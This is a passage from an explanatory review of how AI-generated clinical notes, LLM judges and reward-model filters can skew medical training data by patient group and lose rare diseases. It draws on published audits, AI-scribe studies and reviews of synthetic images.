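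The opioid dose depended far more on the model than on the patient. The same white male reference patient received the higher dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another, though differences in software and prompt format may explain part of this range. When models generate pain notes for training, the choice of model could therefore affect the data more than the patient's race or sex does.

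The findings of these audits are compatible because they tested different labels and different decisions. Even in pain care, the question of bias remains open, because *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication.

Random variation makes all such audits harder to interpret. Young and Matthews cite an experiment by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which a clinical AI agent received the same prompt twice and acted differently in 8.7% of pairs. For caution with controlled substances, the figure was 17.9%. If 10% of a model's answers change when the patient is changed from a man to a woman, some or all of those changes may be noise. Audits of emergency triage have found rates between 9.9% and 43.8% after such a swap, and the upper end is hard to dismiss as noise.

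### How often automatic judges agree with clinicians

*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests the kind of comparison that best-of-*n* selection requires. Each of its 1,026 cases contains a medical image, a question and two answers from different models. Three general practitioners chose the better answer on accuracy, relevance and four other criteria, and 32 models then judged the same pairs on the same criteria.

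OpenAI's o1 agreed with the doctors most often, in 68.86% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. Five specialised medical models scored between 51% and 58%, so medical training did not make them good judges. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by keeping only questions that at most two of five small models could answer, so a reward model would probably do better on a typical mix of notes.

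Some of the details are doubtful. GPT-4o's overall score is 52.06%, but its scores for the 13 organs average 56.3%. Several models scored exactly 72% or 76% on heart images, which is impossible with the 80 heart cases the paper lists but would fit 50. With 50 cases, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, too wide to rank judges by organ. The researchers also report that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer, but this is always true when three people choose between two options.

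Judges that read text have often done better. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared agreement rates from 13 of them. In those 13, language models agreed with experts in 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%. The reference standard can change the result greatly. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

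A high agreement rate can also be uninformative. If clinicians accept 90% of notes, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time and filters out nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with a scale on which 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In an example from Li and colleagues, a judge's raw agreement was 80% but its kappa was 0.59.

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, compared Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 with physicians on five tasks and gave each model the published scoring rubric. The table shows how often their scores matched.

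| Task | Two physicians | Best commercial model and a physician |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult published cases (*NEJM* CPCs) | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Teaching cases (*NEJM* Healer) | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Real emergency cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Treatment decisions (Grey Matters) | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The best model came close to the physicians on most tasks, but which model was best varied by task. On the landmark cases, Gemini reached 68%, while Claude and GPT-5 reached only 28% to 30%. Average scores on those cases ranged from 57% for Claude to 74% for Gemini. A developer using a fixed threshold of, say, 65% could therefore get a very different training set by switching judges.

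Agreement with clinicians also depends on what the judge assesses. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five language-model judges in which the best reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. A developer would need to check agreement on each criterion that contributes to the score.

### Length, confidence and dialect

A judge that disagrees with clinicians at random adds noise to the selection, but a consistent preference changes what the next model learns to write. Li and colleagues list several known preferences, including for longer answers, whichever answer comes first, fluent writing with weak reasoning, and the output of related models. These preferences vary between judges. Buckley and colleagues checked on four of their tasks whether models preferred their own output, and found no systematic preference.

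Overconfidence may be a more dangerous trait to reward in medicine. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether judges could tell when an answer expressed appropriate uncertainty. On 50 items, all four language-model judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. The sample is small, but if the pattern holds, a filter would keep notes that commit to a diagnosis without enough evidence. Patients with rare diseases would be especially at risk, because the confident guess is usually a common disease.

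Dialect can also affect scores. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) gives examples in which a reward model reversed its preference between two answers when the text was in African American Language instead of mainstream English. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found that reward models gave higher scores to isolated words used only in this dialect, but often gave lower scores to complete pieces of reasoning written in it. The size and direction of the effect depended on the task and the reward model, so a result for one may not carry over to another.

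Neither study used medical text. In medicine, the problem is most likely to arise in generated conversations where the patient speaks a dialect. If a reward model gave these conversations lower scores, filtering would remove them even when their medical content was correct.

### The same answer for a different patient

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, directly tested whether a reward model treats groups differently. They built 1,737 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the person described was Black or white, or a woman or a man, and whose correct answer should be the same. About half came from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a widely used general reward model from the Skywork family scored each answer under both versions of the prompt. The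 analysis used only answers whose wording needed no change between versions.

The reward model scored the same answer higher under the white version in 69.0% of comparisons and under the male version in 73.8%. The average score differences were 0.243 and 0.236 points, respectively. Because the answer's text was identical, its quality can't explain these differences.

Part of the difference is a constant preference of about 0.24 points for white and male prompts. Best of *n* would cancel this preference because it compares only answers to the same prompt, but a fixed threshold or a top-share rule would not. The rest is a bonus of 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender that the reward model gave an answer when scoring it with the prompt it was written for. This bonus can affect best of *n* too, because it favours answers tailored to the group even when the group is irrelevant.

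How much a 0.24-point gap matters depends on how widely the scores vary. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, notes about women score 0.24 lower on average, and a threshold keeps 25% of the notes about men. The filter then keeps 18% of the notes about women if the standard deviation is 1, and 23.5% if it is 5. A stricter threshold makes the relative imbalance worse. With a standard deviation of 1, a threshold that keeps 5% of the notes about men keeps 3% of those about women.

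This was a general reward model, and a medical one might behave differently. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found a related problem in image reward models, whose scores varied with race and gender in patterns that mirrored real-world demographics. It warns that using these models to curate a dataset applies a demographically skewed filter. Its image pairs also differed in incidental ways, such as earrings or facial hair, so Demir and colleagues' evidence is cleaner.

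### How the two skews combine

The skews of the generator and the filter multiply:

odds of a group in the training set = real odds × generator's distortion × (acceptance rate for the group / acceptance rate for others)

The real odds that a patient with high blood pressure is a woman are 0.478/0.522, or 0.92. In the records generated by Llama 2-13B, the odds were 0.043/0.957, or 0.045, so the generator's distortion, the ratio of generated to real odds, is about 0.05. If a filter then accepted 50% of the records about women and 60% of those about men, women's share would fall from 4.3% to 3.6%.

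In this example the generator causes nearly all the bias, so a better reward model would barely help. Once the developer asks for equal numbers of women and men, the filter becomes the main concern, especially over repeated rounds, because its effect compounds. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* describes a similar chain of bias through annotation, generation and quality control, but presents it as a heuristic rather than an established mechanism.

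A filter can also harm a group by scoring its notes less reliably, even if the average score is fair. Suppose correct notes score one point above the threshold on average and wrong notes one point below. If random error has a standard deviation of 1, the filter keeps 84% of the correct notes and 16% of the wrong ones. If the standard deviation is 2 for one group, perhaps because the reward model saw few such patients in training, the filter keeps only 69% of that group's correct notes and 31% of its wrong ones.

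### How to audit a filter by group

Comparing overall acceptance rates between groups can mislead, because a filter should reject more notes about a group if the generator makes more mistakes about it. It is fairer to compare acceptance rates only for notes that clinicians judge correct. To measure these rates, a team would have clinicians mark a sample of unfiltered notes as correct or wrong, without seeing the notes' scores, and then apply the filter.

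The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. It covers 200 notes for each combination of sex and diagnosis. Sarcoidosis is an uncommon inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs.

| Notes about | Correct | Correct and kept | Wrong | Wrong and kept | Correct share of kept notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, men | 170 | 136 (80%) | 30 | 9 (30%) | 94% |
| Pneumonia, women | 170 | 131 (77%) | 30 | 9 (30%) | 94% |
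| Sarcoidosis, men | 120 | 78 (65%) | 80 | 32 (40%) | 71% |
| Sarcoidosis, women | 120 | 54 (45%) | 80 | 36 (45%) | 60% |

For women with sarcoidosis, the filter keeps correct and wrong notes at the same rate, so it is no better than discarding notes at random. An audit by sex alone or by diagnosis alone would show a milder problem. If sarcoidosis made up 2% of all notes, the overall acceptance rate for correct notes would be 78%, and a developer would see nothing unusual.

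Sample size limits what clinicians can detect this way. The 20-point gap between men and women with sarcoidosis has a margin of error of about 12 points. A team would need about 1,500 correct notes in each group to reliably detect a gap between 60% and 55%. Even a 5-point gap accumulates over repeated rounds, so an audit that a hospital can afford may miss an important bias.

Adding a test that swaps the patient's group, as Demir and colleagues did, takes little extra work, because a program can change "she" to "he" in thousands of notes and compare the scores without a clinician. But this test detects only a reaction to the words. If women with a disease more often have unusual symptoms and the reward model marks those symptoms down, the score will be just as low after the swap, though the clinicians' audit would catch the problem.

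### Quotas, corrected scores and second readings

Quotas for each disease or patient group, like the one Yi and colleagues set for each digit, are easy to fill if the generator can write more notes on request. In the table, the filter keeps 45% of all notes about women with sarcoidosis and 72.5% of those about men with pneumonia, so getting 100 accepted notes would require about 222 candidates for the first group and 138 for the second.

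But a quota corrects only the number of notes in each group. Of the 100 notes about women with sarcoidosis, 40 would still be wrong, compared with six of those about men with pneumonia. A developer who checked only that the groups were the same size would miss these errors.

A better reward model would address the errors themselves. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points. On the landmark cases, 93 scored answers to two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed roughly 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. The newer model probably needed far fewer examples because it already had considerable medical knowledge. A specialist could plausibly score enough answers to fine-tune a model for one rare disease. The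 fine-tuned model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card, so a hospital can keep its records on its own hardware.

To balance the training examples, Buckley and colleagues showed the model rarer scores more often than they occurred in the data. Without this step, the model drifted towards the most common scores, which lowered kappa on one task from 0.72 to 0.51 but left accuracy about the same.

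Demir and colleagues tried to correct the effect of demographic labels during reinforcement learning. Ordinary training with the Skywork reward model made a 4-billion-parameter model more helpful but also increased the differences between groups. Of the four corrections they tested, the most successful on open-ended answers rewrote the responses for one group to refer to the other, scored both sets under the same prompt, and pushed their average scores closer together. With all four, bias still grew, but more slowly, and the model kept most of the gain in helpfulness. Each training run took about 30 hours on three large graphics cards.

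One of these corrections would be easy to adapt for selection. It scores each answer twice, once as written and once with the demographic words swapped, and averages the scores. Two answers that differ only in those words then get the same score, so no threshold can separate them. This doubles the computation for scoring, but the increase is small compared with the computation for training a model.

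This correction has two drawbacks. In reinforcement learning, it led the model to add whole paragraphs of irrelevant commentary about the person's group, possibly because that text scored well under both versions. A filter could favour such text for the same reason. The swap also makes no sense when the group affects the answer, as in pregnancy. Demir and colleagues put 87 of their 1,144 HealthBench pairs in this category, and a team would have to exclude such notes before applying the correction.

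Changing the prompt is the easiest correction. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found prompting and debiasing algorithms promising for reducing demographic bias. Omar and colleagues studied a different problem by inserting one false medical detail into a case. GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, and one additional instruction reduced this to 7.67%. Without such an instruction, a generator that starts from real notes could repeat and embellish their errors.

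Clinicians can also recover good notes by reading what the filter rejected. In the illustration, it rejected 110 notes about women with sarcoidosis, 66 of which were correct. At three minutes per note, a clinician would need five and a half hours to read them all, or five minutes for each correct note recovered. A similar share of the 55 rejected notes about men with pneumonia are correct, but correct notes of that kind are easy to replace. It makes sense to spend the clinician's time on the groups with the lowest acceptance rates and to use the recovered notes to retrain the reward model.

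### Adding missing patients on purpose

Developers can also use generated data to correct a skew in real records. The chest X-ray study and the FairPlay system described at the start both narrowed the differences between groups by generating patients from chosen groups.

Baggio (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, argues that this may only make a dataset look fair. A generator that has seen few patients from deprived areas has to fill the gaps with patterns from everyone else, and nobody can easily inspect how it does so. Baggio gives a hypothetical dataset in which people from deprived areas make up 0.5% of participants but 15% of the target population. If the dataset had 1,000 participants, only five would be from these areas, and a researcher would need to generate about 171 more to reach 15%, or about 34 for each real one.

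Baggio makes an ethical argument and reports no new measurements, so it does not outweigh the experiments in which adding generated patients helped. But it does identify that adding them is least likely to help when a disease differs in the small group they are meant to represent. A generator may be able to apply what it learned about pneumonia from thousands of patients to a small group, but it cannot learn from other groups how the disease differs in this one. The only convincing test is performance on real patients from the group, which requires collecting at least some of the data that the generated patients were meant to replace.

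Any filter the developer applies afterwards needs the same scrutiny. If a team added 200 notes about women with sarcoidosis, the filter in the illustration would keep 90, and 36 of those would be wrong.

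## What hospital records and published reviews show

When a hospital uses AI to draft its notes, the clinician who edits and signs each draft acts as the filter. The signed notes may later become training data. How well that data represents rare diseases depends on how many notes begin as AI drafts, what clinicians change, and whether a developer can tell which text a model wrote.

### How many hospitals use AI to draft notes

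In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI. The estimate comes from a survey of 2,203 hospitals from April to October 2025, weighted to represent the whole country. The most common use was ambient documentation (73%), in which software listens to a consultation and drafts the note. About a third (34%) used AI to write discharge summaries.

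A year earlier, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) had reported a share of 31.5%, based on a survey that covered only tools integrated with the hospital's record system. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, nearly double.

These figures count hospitals, not notes, so a hospital with an AI scribe in one clinic counts the same as one that uses it everywhere. Use also varies between countries. In *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), a survey of 1,003 UK general practitioners, 14% were using AI scribes in August 2025 and another 39% intended to start soon.

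### How much of the draft clinicians keep

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied a two-month pilot at a Californian health system in 2024. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a note and left 14.9% of notes unedited. The averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. These figures came from the software vendor and covered only 960 of the 7,545 notes. The 31 physicians were volunteers, so they may have trusted the tool more than their colleagues would.

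The physicians checked 356 of the drafts for errors. They found that 18% omitted something the physicians would have included, 11.5% contained invented information, and 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. If physicians had chosen at random which notes to leave unedited, about 0.8% of all notes, or 60 in this pilot, would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. Physicians presumably fix serious errors when they notice them, which would lower that number, but an edited note can still contain its original error.

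One draft recorded an ovarian adenoma when the correct term was thecoma or fibroma, which are less common tumours. The physician rated this error only 2 out of 5 for potential harm. A model trained on many such substitutions would underestimate how often these less common tumours occur.

Clinicians at another Californian health system edited more heavily. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 drafted sections with the signed versions and found that clinicians had cut the total number of clinical terms by 29.1%. A few people did much of the cutting. The mean loss per note was 37 clinical terms, compared with a median of 23. Four of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to classify accepted every draft with no measured change in terminology.

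Variety fell much less than volume. The number of different clinical terms in Cho and colleagues' study fell 2.2%, from 13,633 to 13,338, whereas medical terms more than halved in He and colleagues' loop on clinical notes. The two figures measure different things, because Cho and colleagues compared a draft with its edited version and He and colleagues compared successive models. Cho and colleagues' count also relied on a dictionary that pairs everyday expressions with clinical ones, and many rare diseases have no everyday name.

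Clinicians add text to AI-drafted notes as well as removing it. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) counted 216,199 sentences removed and 165,939 added across 62,811 sections (about 3.4 and 2.6 per section). A closed training loop does not receive human-written data like these additions.

Many of the edits clinicians make to AI-drafted notes concern medical facts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edits in 200 notes. Tests and other orders featured in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Clinicians often replaced a broad diagnosis with a more specific one, such as changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy" (epilepsy that starts in one part of the brain and does not respond well to drugs). This is good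 evidence that editing can restore detail that a model leaves out. But the study sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so it doesn't show how often a vague diagnosis went uncorrected.

Difficult cases may get more attention. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians whose notes required more complex diagnostic reasoning spent more effort on corrections. Difficult cases also have more to correct. The UK general practitioners who used scribes reported errors most often in consultations with several people (38%), complex histories (35%) and consultations not in English (31%).

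Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because everything written in the note may be correct. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, AI-assisted notes were longer than doctors' own notes but recorded fewer symptom variables. One reason was that doctors had not described their examination findings aloud in enough detail for the software to record them. Some findings were still missing after the doctors had added to the drafts by hand. Summaries were also worse for patients who switched between languages, so omissions may affect some groups more than others.

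### Whether anyone can tell which text AI wrote

A signed note may not directly show which sentences a model wrote. In *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026) separated AI-scribed notes from others at two Massachusetts health systems by looking for text recording that the patient had agreed to the technology. This method misses any AI-drafted note without such text. Only 63% of the scribe users in the UK survey said they routinely asked for consent, so the method would probably miss many notes there.

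AI-scribed notes described more psychiatric symptoms, but 9% of the visits had a diagnostic code for depression, compared with 12% of visits without a scribe in the same period. Part of the difference may have existed beforehand, because fewer of the AI-scribed patients had a depression code from the previous two years (17% against 20%). After Castro and colleagues adjusted for earlier diagnoses and other differences, the odds of a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a psychiatric referral were still 17% lower for AI-scribed visits. The study can't establish that the scribe caused this. But a developer who used the codes as training labels could teach a model that the same symptoms indicate depression less often, even if the notes were entirely accurate.

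Hospitals can sometimes trace where the text of a note came from. The record system that Cho and colleagues studied kept both the draft and the signed version in its audit trail. A developer who receives only the signed notes does not have that information.

Researchers and clinicians disagree about how much to disclose. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, on colorectal surgery in the UK, recommends making it compulsory to document what AI contributed to a record. *Response to Sun and Colleagues* argues that clinicians who have edited the text don't need to notify patients, and that transcripts of consultations needn't be retained, since hospitals don't routinely keep them now. This argument concerns patients' autonomy and may be right on that point. Developers, however, need to know where a note's wording came from, and a signature only identifies who is responsible for the note.

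In *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) want developers to disclose the algorithm, settings and code behind any synthetic data they use. Their proposals cover structured records such as tables and explicitly exclude text and images. A similar rule for text would reveal deliberately generated datasets, but it could easily miss ordinary hospital notes that began as AI drafts, because few people would call them synthetic.

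A requirement for representative data would not expose the problem either, because a dataset can contain the right proportions of women, older people and patients with each disease and still consist largely of model-written text. Koul and colleagues also suggest checking that sensitivity, the share of sick patients a model detects, falls by no more than 5% in under-represented groups. This check is more useful because it measures the harm directly, whatever caused it. But one hospital will seldom have enough patients with a rare disease to detect a change that small.

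Regulatory review has gaps too. Castro and colleagues note that scribes do not need a formal review of their effectiveness. The UK taskforce points out that some scribes, such as those used for medical summarisation, do qualify as medical devices. Even then, a single review before sale would not reveal a decline that appears only after retraining.

### The "clinical model autophagy" hypothesis

Shih (2026), in *Clinical Model Autophagy*, predicts that medical models will deteriorate as they train on records that earlier models helped to write. Shih proposes that this will happen through model collapse, with unusual illnesses disappearing first. Shih calls the result "interpretative drift", in which the text stays fluent but its medical meaning shifts towards the normal and benign.

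Shih gives the example of a future model that correctly reports a spot with very high uptake of the radioactive tracer on a cancer scan, but attributes it to normal activity instead of a growing tumour. The correct measurement makes the false explanation more convincing, so a hurried doctor may accept it.

Shih describes this scenario as speculative and writes that it "has not yet been empirically observed at scale". Shih also writes that training on generated data inevitably leads to collapse. That is too strong, because in most experiments error did not grow out of control when the original data was kept in the training set. Shih cites He and colleagues for several central claims, so the article adds little independent evidence to theirs.

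Existing records are one reason to doubt a rapid decline. Suppose a hospital has ten years of notes, with the same number from each year, and AI drafted half of last year's notes. Only 5% of the archive would have started as AI drafts. After four more years at that rate, the share would be 18%. A developer who used only the latest two years of notes, to keep up with current drugs and guidelines, would lose this protection, because by then half of those notes would have started as AI drafts.

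Clinicians' edits are another reason, since they correct facts and add new information. But not all clinicians edit equally, and four left the terminology of every draft unchanged. Clinicians could also edit less carefully as they get used to the software, and Taylor and colleagues recommend monitoring for this.

Developers can also choose what to train on. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examines how to do this with clinicians' edits. The researchers worked at or with Abridge, which sells AI scribes. Using Abridge's data from 30,000 real consultations, they estimated that more than 45% of edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. For example, a clinician might have added a laboratory result that nobody mentioned in the conversation. The addition may well be true, but a model trained to reproduce it learns to write results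 that are not in its input.

Real edits are not publicly available, so Jeong and colleagues simulated them. They had three small language models draft summaries for 5,821 hospital admissions, then used GPT-5.5 to revise each draft towards the clinician-written summary. Training on all the revisions made new drafts more like clinicians' summaries but also increased unsupported content. In a second version, the researchers first reversed edits that were unsupported or reflected personal style. This kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the extra unsupported content. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the simulated edits and judged them all reasonable, which is encouraging, but the sample was small.

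The same filter could remove correct diagnoses of rare diseases. If a biopsy shows sarcoidosis but the result isn't in the model's input, the filter treats the clinician's correction to the model's draft as unsupported and removes it. That is the right decision for a model that should write only what its input supports, but the training set loses a correct case of sarcoidosis and may keep the draft's more common diagnosis instead. Adding the biopsy report to the input would let the developer keep the correction.

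### Why a lack of reported damage is weak evidence

Researchers could link a deployed model's decline to AI-written records only if they knew how much of its training data AI had written, had a similar model trained without that text, and had test results for the diseases most likely to disappear. Cho and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues compared drafts with signed notes but did not train new models on the notes, so their studies could not have detected this kind of damage.

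A decline in a model's performance is even harder to notice for rare diseases. A hospital that sees 100,000 patients a year will see about ten with a disease that affects one in 10,000. If a model's detection rate for that disease fell from 80% to 60%, it would miss four patients instead of two, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance. To count the missed cases, doctors would also have to discover that those patients had the disease, perhaps years later and at another hospital.

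Ambient documentation became widespread only recently, and a developer needs time to collect notes, train a model and deploy it. The lack of clear reports is therefore evidence mainly against a sudden and severe decline in common diagnoses, which hospitals would be more likely to notice. It is only weak evidence against the gradual loss of rare ones.

Shih proposes two precautions. Record systems would attach a tamper-evident mark to every AI-assisted entry, making it possible to measure the share of AI-drafted text. Hospitals would also keep verified notes written without generative AI in separate "Human Vaults", which could supply the real data that limits drift.

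A vault would have its own skews. Shih acknowledges that older human records contain historical biases. New additions would increasingly come from places that don't use AI, and Richwine and colleagues found that these differ from the rest. Hospitals in the most deprived areas were 5.5 percentage points less likely to use generative AI than others, and hospitals in a larger system were 16.3 points more likely to use it than independent ones. A vault would therefore need the same checks on patient groups and diseases as any other training set.

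### What 160 studies of generated medical images found

There is more evidence on deliberately generated data, especially images. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 studies published between January 2020 and September 2025. Each study trained a diagnostic model on generated images and measured its performance.

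Models trained only on generated images usually did worse than models trained on real ones. For outlining structures such as tumours, the median relative change in the Dice coefficient was –10.2%, equivalent to a drop from 0.80 to about 0.72. This coefficient measures the overlap between the model's outline and the reference outline, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

Adding generated images to real ones brought modest gains. Median accuracy rose by 4.3%, for example from 80% to 83.4%, and recall, the share of sick patients detected, rose by 5.3%. The Dice coefficient improved by only 1.2%. These comparisons used real images alone as the baseline, so they don't show whether generated images work better than simpler methods, such as adding rotated copies of the real images.

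Folguera-Profitós and colleagues judged only 60 of the 160 studies (38%) to have a low risk of bias. In some studies, the images used to build the generator may not have been separate from those used for testing. If they overlap, the generator can pass information about the test images into the training set and make the result look better than it is. The risk-of-bias ratings are uncertain too, because the two reviewers often disagreed before settling on a final judgement. The medians don't weight studies by size, and one study could contribute several results.

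Publication bias could inflate the gains, because researchers are more likely to write up a method that worked and journals are more likely to accept it. If adding generated images had no effect on average, results might still vary around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6.4%. If only the positive results were published, their median would be 4.3%, the same as the reported gain in accuracy. This example is extreme and doesn't show that the real gain is zero. The usual test for publication bias checks whether less precise studies report larger effects, but more than 80% of the studies lacked complete information on sample size and variation. The review also excluded preprints, which may include some unsuccessful experiments.

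Publication bias is less likely to explain the poor results from training on generated images alone, because researchers promoting a generator have little reason to exaggerate its failures. These results are therefore more credible than the size of the gains from adding generated images, and more relevant to the many text projects that train only on generated data.

The figures from the image studies apply poorly to text. Nearly three-quarters of those studies used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. A language model already has broad medical knowledge before it writes any notes, so it may need fewer real examples. But a small error can change the meaning of a text more abruptly, since adding the word "no" to a report can reverse a diagnosis, while a slightly wrong patch of grey may not change what an X-ray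 shows.

Even rewriting real notes can remove specialist detail. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) compared human-written notes with versions rephrased by three language models. The rephrased notes were shorter and easier to read but contained fewer anatomical and specialist terms. Medical devices and genes were among the five types of concept that the models most often left out. Many rare diseases are genetic, so a developer who rephrases notes to protect privacy should check that gene names are still there.
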